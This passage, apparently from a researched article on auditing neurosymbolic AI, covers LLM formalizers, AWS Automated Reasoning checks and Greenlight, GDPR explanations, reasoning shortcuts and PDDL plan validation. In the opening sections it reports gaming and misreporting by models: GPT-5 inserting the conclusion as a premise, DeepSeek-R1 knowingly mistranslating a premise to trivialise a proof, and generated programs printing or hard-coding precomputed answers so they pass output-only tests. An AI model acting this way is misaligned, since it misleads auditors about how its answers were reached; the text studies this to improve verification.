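Kim and colleagues got worse results when they split the work into two stages, the first to write the premises and the second to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. Most often, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes distorted the premises at the first stage. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needed the premise that Tokyo hosted those games. Instead, DeepSeek-R1 translated the statement about Tokyo as a statement about the last Olympics. This made the proof trivial, as DeepSeek-R1 had noted in its reasoning text. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions but not this mistranslation,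 because DeepSeek-R1 used the same premises at both stages. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed it.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before the program. They collected 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but they did at least some of it themselves in 85% of the reasoning texts, and in 77% they reached a complete answer before writing the formulas.

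Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) made use of the earlier answer. Some printed it, some had part of it written into the code, and a few searched in an order that would find it first. The difference between these programs and the rest is clear in the cases where the earlier answer was wrong.

| What the program did | Cases with a wrong earlier answer | Program still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the earlier answer | 19 | 0 |
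| Had part of it written in | 13 | 1 |
| Searched in an order that favoured it | 2 | 2 |
| Searched independently | 84 | 32% |

All 26 programs that only printed a correct earlier answer passed the usual test, which checks only the output. Such a program offers no more assurance than the chain-of-thought it came from. It is also hard to establish that a program's answer is independent of the earlier text, since 37 of the 84 programs in the last row printed the same wrong answer as the text before them. Those programs may have repeated a misreading of the problem.

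Amonkar and colleagues removed 97% of the premature solving, with no loss of accuracy, by replacing the names, times and durations in the scheduling problems with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This also assures an auditor of something that reading the program cannot establish, that the model did not fit the program to a preferred answer, because it was never given the values. In the shop's case, the model would have to translate the refund policy before any customer complained. It could still leave out the exception, but not to produce a refusal for this particular customer.

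### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that works in this order. It tests a chatbot's replies against a company's written rules. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook or compliance manual (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*). The software identifies the key concepts, splits the text into units, translates each unit into logic and combines the results into a set of rules and variables. AWS invites the customer to review and edit this set.

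Customers can also test the rules with generated scenarios and test the translation from ordinary language with sample questions and answers, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes. Once the system is live, several language models translate each exchange with the chatbot into values for the variables, and a solver checks those values against the rules. A rule can therefore be wrong even when the translation is correct, and HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to work out whether the rules or the translation caused a failed test.

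With the shop's policy, a reviewer would see a rule that clearance items are not refundable. The rule looks right unless the reviewer remembers the exception. A test with a faulty clearance item would expose the error, but only if someone thought to run it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) suggests that reviewers need help. In this study of a related task, people reviewed changes to the rules for who may use a cloud system. A readable summary, checked against a formal analysis of the rules, raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

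AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) gives the headline figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a maximum, and it can be read in two ways. It may mean that the check passes 99% of correct responses. If a chatbot gives 900 right replies and 100 wrong ones, a check that passes 891 of the right ones meets that standard even if it also passes every wrong one. The figure may instead mean that 99% of the replies that pass are correct, which is a much stronger claim but could be true of a check that passes very few. On either reading, "correct" means correct by the formal rules unless someone has also compared the replies with the original document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how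 well the customer has defined the policy.

No independent test of the 99% figure appears to have been published. Outside experts gave only opinions when the product was announced. One of them, Peter van der Putten of Leiden University, told ITPro (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*) that the checks could be very useful in narrow fields with known rules but were no "silver bullet". The contract results of Wang and colleagues show how hard the translation can be, but they don't measure Amazon's product, which uses several translators and lets people correct the rules.

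At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that the check will "show you exactly how it reached that conclusion". That is fair as a description of the check's own conclusion, but the check runs after the chatbot has written its reply, so the derivation is only a certificate for that reply and not a record of how the chatbot produced it.

The same limit applies to AWS Greenlight, a newer service that checks the actions of AI agents. A language model drafts the rules, people approve them, and the service blocks any action that breaks one. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that reviewers can see which past actions a proposed rule would have blocked, which should make a bad rule easier to spot. One early user, the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, wants a record of why its agents made each decision. Greenlight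 can show which rule allowed or blocked an action, but not why the agent attempted it. An Amazon speaker quoted in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* said the proof holds only for the rules and the system the customer has specified.

### Recording the source of every premise

If translation is the weak point, a system can require evidence for each premise before the solver uses it. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. The language model proposes facts and if-then rules, and a gate admits only those for which it finds support in the source text. The system records that support so that a reader can trace an answer back through the derivation to the original wording. It also reads each question twice and gives no answer if the two readings disagree.

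A second restriction is that the model may state as facts only things that cannot be derived from a rule. In the shop's case, it could state that the kettle came from the clearance sale or that it leaks, but not that it is refundable, because that must be derived from a rule. This would prevent a model from adding the conclusion as a premise, as GPT-5 did. It would not restore a missing exception, so the check against the source would still be needed.

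For contracts, that check is itself a language model, and Li and colleagues warn that it can share the misreadings of the model it checks. To measure its effect, they kept the two readings fixed and switched the check on and off. With DeepSeek as the model, 252 wrong answers passed the comparison of the two readings. The check stopped 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers, and let the other 189 through with their sources attached. With Seed as the model, it stopped 8 of 128 wrong answers. On a separate set of legal reasoning problems, a plain solver without any of these controls got 98.8% right and the full system got 97.1%, a difference that chance could explain. So the solver accounts for most of the accuracy, and the check mainly replaces wrong answers with refusals to answer.

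The experiments also fell short of the design in ways that would matter to an auditor. Some versions of the software did not save a complete certificate for every question. In the main legal test, only an instruction in the prompt restricted the vocabulary, and the team tested the actual barrier later, on recorded outputs.

*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) gives the language model much less to do. The system answers mathematics questions with 5,741 hand-written routes, each for one form of problem. For example, when asked how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three particular people may be neighbours, the model outputs only the name of the problem type and two numbers, n = 7 and k = 3. Ordinary code then counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three in different gaps between them, and multiplies to get 144. The code logs each step,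 and a separate program turns the log into prose. That program has no access to the question and cannot add a step, so the explanation describes the steps the code actually ran.

On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and declined to answer the other 220. Bruno states that the routes were written with those problems in view. On three sets of school word problems that the routes were not written for, between 68.4% and 95.7% of Moxia's answers were correct. The errors usually arose when the model turned a word problem into plausible but wrong equations, so that the problem was, in Bruno's phrase, "solved faithfully and wrongly".

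No language model was involved in 1,996 of the correct MATH answers. Fixed patterns recognised the problem and fixed code solved it, so a reader could answer the selection question completely from a log. But someone has to write a route for every form of problem, and hand-written code has its own faults. Moxia also produces Lean theorems for many of its answers. When Bruno first compiled all the theorems for the test problems, seven failed, and two of those were false statements attached to correct answers. Bruno has since repaired the seven and published the answers, explanations and theorems, but not the program that produced them. Outsiders can therefore check that the steps are valid, but they have to trust Bruno that the program executed those steps.

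### What a refused applicant can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

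The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

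A refused loan would count, though a refused kettle refund would probably be too minor. Suppose a lender's policy refuses applicants who missed a payment in the past year, unless the bank caused the error, and the translation again omits the exception. The solver then refuses an applicant whose bank was at fault. In plain words, its derivation reads: "You missed a payment in March, and we refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year." This explanation is short and clear, and it correctly states the rule the system applied, but that rule isn't the lender's policy.

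The solver can also show whether changing a fact would change the decision, as the court suggested. When "bank error" is changed from yes to no, the result is still a refusal. The applicant learns that the bank's mistake made no difference and can object that the policy says it should. The guarantee of faithfulness that Lyu and colleagues offered is very useful here, because the applicant can see the wrong rule and contest it. A language model's own explanation might have cited the policy correctly and hidden the fact that the system applied a different rule.

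A derivation with hundreds of lines would fail the court's test unless someone shortened it, and if a language model writes the summary, the guarantee no longer covers what the applicant reads. If a model also misread the applicant's letters and recorded "no bank error", the solver's explanation would start from that record and not show how the mistake was made. The ruling covers the procedure by which a company uses personal data, which includes reading the letters, so the lender should at least disclose what the model recorded. The court did not have to decide how much a company must say about why a neural network read a document as it did.

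The reasoning is less auditable when the solver only checks a decision that a language model has already made, as in Amazon's design. The derivation then shows that the lender's rules permit a refusal. It doesn't show how the lender reached that refusal, which is what the applicant asked, because the language model made the decision.

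## Image-based systems whose symbols carry the wrong meaning

In the loan example, the solver relied on a language model's record of the applicant's letters, so a misread letter could have led to a refusal. Image-based systems depend on a similar record. A neural network turns a picture into named facts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and fixed rules turn those facts into a decision. Even if every rule is correct, the network may attach the names to the wrong things, because its training often includes no examples of what each name means.

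### From pixels to facts to a decision

DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, is probably the best-known system of this kind. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how it works. A programmer writes the rules and marks some of the facts as neural predicates, which means that a network estimates their probabilities from the image. (Researchers also call these facts concepts.) To find the probability of a decision y for an image x, the program adds up the probabilities of every combination of facts c that leads to y under the rules:

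p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all c for which the rules give y

Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

Training usually uses only the correct decisions as labels, because labelling every light and pedestrian in every picture is expensive. When the correct decision is "stop", training can make the network more likely to choose it by raising the probability of a red light, a pedestrian, or both, regardless of which is in the picture. The names "red light" and "pedestrian" affect training only through the rule, which treats them the same way.

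Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that a network can comply with the rules by using facts that don't mean what their names suggest. They therefore dispute the common belief that complying with the rules makes the learned facts easier for people to understand. Researchers call this problem a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a network that fits the training decisions as well as possible but whose facts don't match the true ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts can affect any design, not only DeepProbLog, if its training rewards only correct decisions and its rules allow a correct decision to follow from wrong facts.

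### Pedestrians reported as red lights

Suppose the network has learned to report "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians. An ordinary car must stop for either. An ambulance in an emergency may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes |
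| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes |

The ordinary car makes the right decision every time, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its trace reads: "There is a red light. Cars stop at red lights. Stop." The trace accurately shows how the rules produced the decision, and a reader who has only the trace has no reason to doubt it. A reader who also has the picture can see that there is no red light. If nobody checks the picture, the error may go unnoticed until someone puts the same network in an ambulance, which is allowed to run red lights and so drives at a pedestrian.

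The error can also undermine a formal proof of safety. Engineers might prove that the ambulance stops whenever the fact "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid, but it would protect nobody because this network never outputs that fact.

### Three digits that are all zero

Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network reads three images of handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can meet this requirement by reading every image as 0. Given images of 3, 4 and 7, it would then produce 0 + 0 = 0, which is correct arithmetic but unrelated to the images.

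The usual version of this task is harder to satisfy because the training data includes the actual sum, but even this may not be enough to make a network read the digits correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues consider a training set with only two examples, a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. More examples can fix this. If the training set also includes two 5s that add up to 10, the network must read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. If it also includes a 5 and a 3 that add up to 8, the network must read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

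### Counting the readings that fit

For small tasks, every reading that fits the rules can be counted. For example, a system might have to say whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are different. The right answer is "same" for 00 and 11, and "different" for 01 and 10. A network that reads the two digits together could report either 00 or 11 for each "same" pair and still be right, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The "different" pairs also have four, so 4 × 4 = 16 readings always lead to the right answer, and 15 of them are unintended.

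If M combinations of facts lead to the same decision, the network can output any of the M for each of them, which gives M^M possibilities. The number of shortcuts is the product of these counts over all decisions, minus 1 for the intended reading. This assumes that the training data includes every combination and that the network can learn any reading. With the two facts "red light" and "pedestrian", one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

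The count falls sharply if the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way. Then there are only four possible readings:

| How the network reads a digit | Fits "same or different" | Fits the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0 and 1 as 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 | Yes | No, because 0 + 0 would become 2 |
| Everything as 0 | No | No |
| Everything as 1 | No | No |

One shortcut remains for "same or different", and none for the sum. So the number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training examples, and what the network can learn. It also depends on the training goal, which can penalise some readings even when they lead to the right decisions.

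An auditor can estimate the count from the task alone, before anyone trains a network, and Marconato and colleagues describe software that does this for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example in which no swap of two names fits the rules but a longer cycle of exchanged names does, so checking only for two-name swaps isn't enough.

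### Correct decisions from incorrect facts

Experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn the shortcuts that the count shows are possible. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) trained several systems on decisions alone, then compared the systems' facts with labels that the systems had not used. They repeated each test with ten random starting points.

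The driving test used dashcam pictures, six facts, and a choice between stopping and going forward. One of the digit tests used the digits 0 to 4, with only four different pairs in the training data. The table gives the accuracy of the decisions and the F1 score of the facts. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses facts or outputs false ones.

| Test | Measure | DeepProbLog (adapted) | Song and Hoehndorf's method | Training with labelled facts |
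|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Decisions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Facts | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Digits | Decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits | Facts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The three systems would seem equally good to anyone who looked only at their decisions. But shortcuts don't explain all the errors in the facts, since the driving network scored only 0.46 even when it was trained on labels for every fact. Some of those facts may be hard to recognise.

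Ordinary digit addition is a cleaner test, because training with labels raises the score on the digits to 0.99. Without labels, one system got 98.5% of the sums right but scored only 0.21 on the digits. One shortcut is to swap the left and right digits, which doesn't change the sum.

Song and Hoehndorf add background rules to the training that make some combinations of facts less likely without forbidding them. On digit addition, this raised the score for facts to 0.50. Most of the gain came from a single rule about the order of the digits, which worked because the researchers had built the data to follow it. Whoever uses the method must therefore know which rule will separate the confused facts. A badly chosen rule can do harm. When the researchers deliberately added one that favoured a shortcut, the facts moved towards that shortcut.

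### Labelling some of the facts

The most direct remedy is to train the network on examples of what the names mean. Concept bottleneck models do this for every fact. People choose a list of concepts and label them in the training images, and the system then decides from those concepts alone. Marra and colleagues point out that this requires a suitable list and usually a lot of labelling, which many hybrid systems were supposed to avoid. Some newer versions use a pretrained vision-language model instead of human labels, but they can inherit its mistakes. If the system also learns its own rules, those rules can be wrong even when the concepts are perfect.

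A few labels are sometimes enough to give symbols the right meaning. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used an addition task with a limited set of sums and labelled one image of each digit. Their system uses the network's internal representation to compare each new image with the labelled ones, and favours the digit whose example is closest. This raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits from 0.04 to 0.96. First training an ordinary network on the same labelled images, plus over 150 altered copies, raised it only to 0.55.

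The choice of which facts to label also matters. When the researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 but no other digit, DeepProbLog scored 0.01. In another task, with coloured shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The method helped much less with driving. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 facts in each of 126 pictures, and the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with large differences between runs. Pedestrians vary more in appearance than handwritten examples of the same digit, since a pedestrian can appear at any size, in any light, and partly behind a car. Marconato and colleagues report in their review that no remedy tried on this driving benchmark removed every shortcut. They also warn that, in the worst case, labels would have to cover every combination of facts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled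 combinations correctly and still misread the rest.

### Training on several tasks

Training on a second task can help a network distinguish facts that the first task lets it confuse. If the same network also has to make the ambulance's decisions, a pedestrian alone and a red light alone no longer lead to the same result. Only a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian at a red light still do, since both vehicles stop in either case. By the earlier formula, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 2² − 1 = 3. In all three, the network makes mistakes about whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present.

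For the two addition examples above, training on the product as well as the sum is not quite enough to guarantee the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues suggest this pair of tasks and state that only the intended reading fits both, but the network could still exchange 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, without changing any sum or product. Adding a third task that they discuss, whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out these exchanges.

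Each additional task requires its own set of correct decisions. For the ambulance task, someone would need pictures from emergencies, including some with pedestrians, and the right decision for each. It may also be hard to think of a natural task that separates the facts in question.

### Reporting uncertainty about the facts

If the training data doesn't determine what a name means, the system could at least report low confidence in it. A method called BEARS trains several networks to make the same decisions while using different facts where possible. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, and another might label red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence in both facts but high confidence in green lights, which every network labels the same way.

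A single network often can't express this uncertainty, because many systems treat the facts as independent. In the "same or different" task, a system that can't tell 0 from 1 should divide its confidence for the pair 10 equally between 10 and 01. If it treats the digits as independent, it has to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1. Each of the four pairs then has a probability of 0.25, so half the total is on 00 and 11, which give the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the system towards a confident choice, whether or not that choice is right.

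In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, using three networks instead of one reduced the gap between the system's confidence in its facts and their accuracy from 0.33 to 0.18. The facts themselves did not improve (their F1 score went from 0.33 to 0.29), so an auditor would learn which facts to distrust but not what is in the picture. The method also requires training and running several networks, and Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten are usually enough.

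### Correction by people

People can correct a fact and let the rules produce a new decision. If an operator changes "red light" to "pedestrian", the ambulance stops. Marra and colleagues note that such corrections can also serve as training data, so that the network is less likely to repeat the mistake. But someone has to compare the facts with the picture, and there may be no time for this in a moving ambulance. Correcting facts before the vehicle is on the road is much the same as labelling, and people can use an uncertainty estimate like the one from BEARS to find the pictures where a label would help most.

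Renaming the facts after training takes less work but doesn't always work. If the network has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", an engineer can swap the names back. But if it reports both as "red light", renaming can't separate them, because both produce the same fact.

### Tracing the decision back to pixels

The remedies above are meant to give the facts the right meaning. Another approach extends the explanation back through the network, so that a reader can see which parts of the image led to each fact. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages, each with a mathematical guarantee.

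In one of their examples, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and answers no when asked whether the first is greater. The first stage looks for a smallest set of digits that forces this answer. The 0 at the start of the first number and the 1 at the start of the second are enough, because whatever the other digits are, the first number is at most 3 and the second is at least 4.

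The second stage explains why the network read those two images as 0 and 1. It tests each pixel in turn and discards it if a verification program proves that the network would still read the same digit when that pixel varies freely. The remaining pixels are the explanation. As long as they keep their values, no change to the rest of the image can alter the result.

For a driving system, this could expose the shortcut directly. If the pixels that force the fact "red light" all lie on a person's coat, a reader can see that the name is wrong. This partly answers the selection question for the neural part, something the rule trace cannot do.

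Many different sets of pixels may be enough for an explanation, and which one the program finds depends on the order in which it tests pixels. Paul and colleagues found that testing from the top left leaves an explanation mostly near the bottom of the image. They instead tested dark pixels and pixels near the edge first, which gives clearer pictures. The resulting explanation is still correct, but its appearance partly reflects that order. The explanation also doesn't show why training made the network respond to those pixels.

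The method is slow even for tiny networks. The largest test was a Pac-Man-style puzzle in which the system finds the shortest path through a 25-cell grid. Its network had a single hidden layer of 128 units. An explanation took about eight minutes on average on a laptop and contained 1,617 of the image's 10,000 pixels. Across all the tests, average times ranged from 48 seconds to about ten minutes.

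Dividing the work between the network and the rules made this possible. The researchers also trained purely neural systems for the same tasks, but those networks were too large for the verification program to handle in a reasonable time. A network that reads real street scenes would usually be far larger than the ones the researchers could explain. A faster method, which estimates how much each pixel matters, took about a second for the hybrid systems but gives no guarantee. The two-stage method also assumes that the network reads each part of the image separately, as it does with digits and grid cells, but a street scene doesn't divide as neatly into parts.

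### Named facts can be tested

A defender of these systems can reply that a wrong fact can at least be tested. If a network has an output called "pedestrian", an auditor can collect labelled pictures and measure how often the output is right. The auditor can't do this for an activation in the middle of an ordinary network, because it has no name and so there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

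Song and Hoehndorf's experiments support this reply. When they removed one term from their training formula, the accuracy of the driving decisions hardly changed (0.768 to 0.766), but the F1 score for the facts fell from 0.36 to 0.11. They could detect this drop only because the facts had names and labels. With a purely neural system, they would have had to work out what its internal signals stood for before testing them.

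To catch a network that uses pedestrians as a shortcut for recognizing red lights, an auditor needs test pictures that show one without the other. Suppose the auditor checks "red light" on 1,000 street scenes, and only 20 of them show a pedestrian without a red light. A network that gets those 20 wrong and all the others right is still 98% accurate. A few dozen pictures of pedestrians on open roads and red lights at empty crossings would expose the shortcut.

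An auditor without labels can train several systems on the same decisions and compare the facts they produce. Marconato and colleagues note that disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, but the systems may also agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

A good test score also applies only to the kinds of scene in the test. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that these errors appear when people reuse the facts for a new task. A car maker that tests only stopping decisions has little reason to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. An ambulance operator who takes over the network should therefore test both facts again before adding the emergency rule.

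## Plans that pass a validator, and how they were chosen

The driving systems chose one action at a time from the facts in a single picture. A planner must choose a whole sequence of actions, where each action changes the facts that the next one depends on. If those facts and actions are written in a formal language, a program called a validator can replay the sequence and confirm that it reaches the goal. The validator checks plans as Lean's kernel checks proofs, and in both cases the result doesn't depend on where the plan or proof came from.

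### Three blocks and two plans

Planning problems are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes its two files. The domain file sets out the rules of a small world, including the available actions. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) notes that PDDL specifies what to achieve, and the planner works out how.

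Suppose a robot hand can move three blocks, A, B and C. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on C. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on that block. It can put a block on the table or on another block that has nothing on it. A validator would replay one plan as follows.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
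| 1 | Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Lift A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table |
| 4 | Put A on C | The hand holds A, nothing is on C | A is on C; B and C are on the table |

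The final state includes "A is on C", so the validator accepts the plan. It would have rejected a plan that began by lifting A, because C starts on top of A. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works this way, after checking that it can parse the actions.

The validator would also accept a plan that puts C on B at step 2. That plan also has four steps and ends with A on C, but it leaves all the blocks in one tower. A reader can follow and check both plans but can't tell from either one why a system would pick it over the other.

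### Critics that can only object

A validator can be used to reject bad plans guessed by a language model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design of this kind, called LLM-Modulo, in which several critics examine each plan the model produces. Hard critics test correctness and may be simulators or validators such as VAL, the standard one for PDDL. Soft critics assess style or fit with the user's preferences and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt, which can be as brief as "try again" or can list every fault. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

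Any plan that passes the hard critics is correct by their criteria, but whether a plan passes depends on the language model's guesses. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics' approval to the "no objection" certificates of NASA mission planning, in which each reviewer, human or automated, clears a plan only from their own perspective. The comparison accurately describes what approval means, but it doesn't explain why the model proposed the plan.

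An auditor would learn more from a log of the rounds than from the final plan. The log might show that the model first proposed lifting A, that the validator rejected that step, and that the model then proposed lifting C. The auditor would then know why the system abandoned its first attempt, but not why the model went on to put C on the table rather than on B, because the validator would have accepted either.

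In the original experiments, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced alone were valid. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, it solved 82% of the block problems and 70% of a set of logistics problems, but only about 10% of block problems with disguised names. Kambhampati and colleagues took the drop when names were disguised as a sign that the models were retrieving familiar plans rather than working out new ones.

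### Leaving the choice to a classical planner

The model can instead write the problem file and leave the planning to a classical planner, a search program that needs no neural network. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a human expert supplies the domain file, GPT-4 writes the problem file, the planner finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

In its first problem file, which described five blocks, GPT-4 used a made-up fact called "empty" and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. After seeing one worked example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve. The system solved 90% of its block problems with such examples and none without them. GPT-4 planning alone produced valid plans for at most 30%. Its plan for the five blocks, for example, was invalid because it put block 3 on block 5 and two lines later tried to put block 2 there as well.

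It is easier to find out why a plan was selected in this design, because the planner chooses among the valid plans and its search follows published rules. An auditor with a log of the search could reconstruct the choice, as with HAGeo's added points in geometry. But the log might completely explain the choice without giving anyone a reason to prefer the plan. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) runs its planner in a mode that returns the first plan it finds. A planner in that mode might put C on the table only because it tried that action before stacking.

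### Language models that plan as well as planners

Language models can now plan. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, gave the models the PDDL files, and checked every plan with the validator VAL. In a second test, they replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner they tested, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

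| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's small drop counts against the idea that it only retrieves familiar plans. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised a well-known puzzle despite the random names, but only in four of the eight domains. In the other four, it solved just seven fewer tasks than with the original names. Classical planners still need far less compute and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

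This progress makes plans harder to audit. An auditor can replay the search that Scorpion Maidu used to choose a plan. VAL's verdict is just as strong for a plan from Gemini, but a neural network chose that plan. The plans can also be too long to read comfortably, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

Gemini's reasoning text does offer reasons. With blocks, it often describes a familiar strategy of putting every block on the table and then building up. That would explain step 2 of the plan above if the text matches the computation. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that it may not, and so scores only the actions, checking them against hidden PDDL files.

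They also check every action, because an agent can reach its goal after taking an illegal action. Their best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it submitted a complete plan. When agents acted step by step and one illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The systems recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of attempts. The models were smaller and older than those at the top of the table and worked from descriptions in ordinary language, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

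Language models have also become better at writing the formal files. PDDLCoder writes, tests and revises both the domain file and the problem file. Its plans worked for 89.6% of 106 test problems, compared with at most 74.5% for language models that planned directly and 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier file-writing systems. Laule and colleagues ran the plans in a separate simulated environment with its own rules. Checking the plans only against PDDLCoder's files would have missed any mistakes in those files.

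### Facts and effects missing from the files

In one of PDDLCoder's test problems, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. Language models often produce plans that move a ring while another ring is on top of it. If the domain file doesn't require the ring to be free, the validator accepts such a plan. PDDLCoder therefore uses another language model to look for impossible steps. It gives that model the plan and the original description but not the formal files, so that their design does not influence the check.

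A missing effect can do as much harm as a missing precondition. Suppose B is a cardboard box that collapses under C's weight. The domain file doesn't mention weight, so the validator still accepts the plan that puts C on B. The plan is readable, but a reader who has never seen the box has no reason to doubt it. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in scheduling. If the formal files omit a dependency between jobs, the planner can still find a plan, but it may skip actions the original task required. When the model first set out the structure of the task explicitly, the share of correct plans rose from 0.1% to 79.3%.

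The problem file can also misstate the start or the goal. In *Planetarium* (2024), 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem files looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap remains when a system checks and repairs its files. The system accepts a file only if a planner can solve it, VAL accepts the plan, and a language model judges that the file matches the description. On problems that involve time or quantities, 73.3% of the files passed all three checks but only 6.7% matched the reference file.

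A file can differ from the reference and still be right, so the true error rate is lower than those figures suggest. Rosa and colleagues therefore compared 24 files directly with the descriptions. The language model's judgement matched theirs for 13 of the 24, and it had accepted three files that misrepresented the task. Most of their experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

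### Asking "why not that action?"

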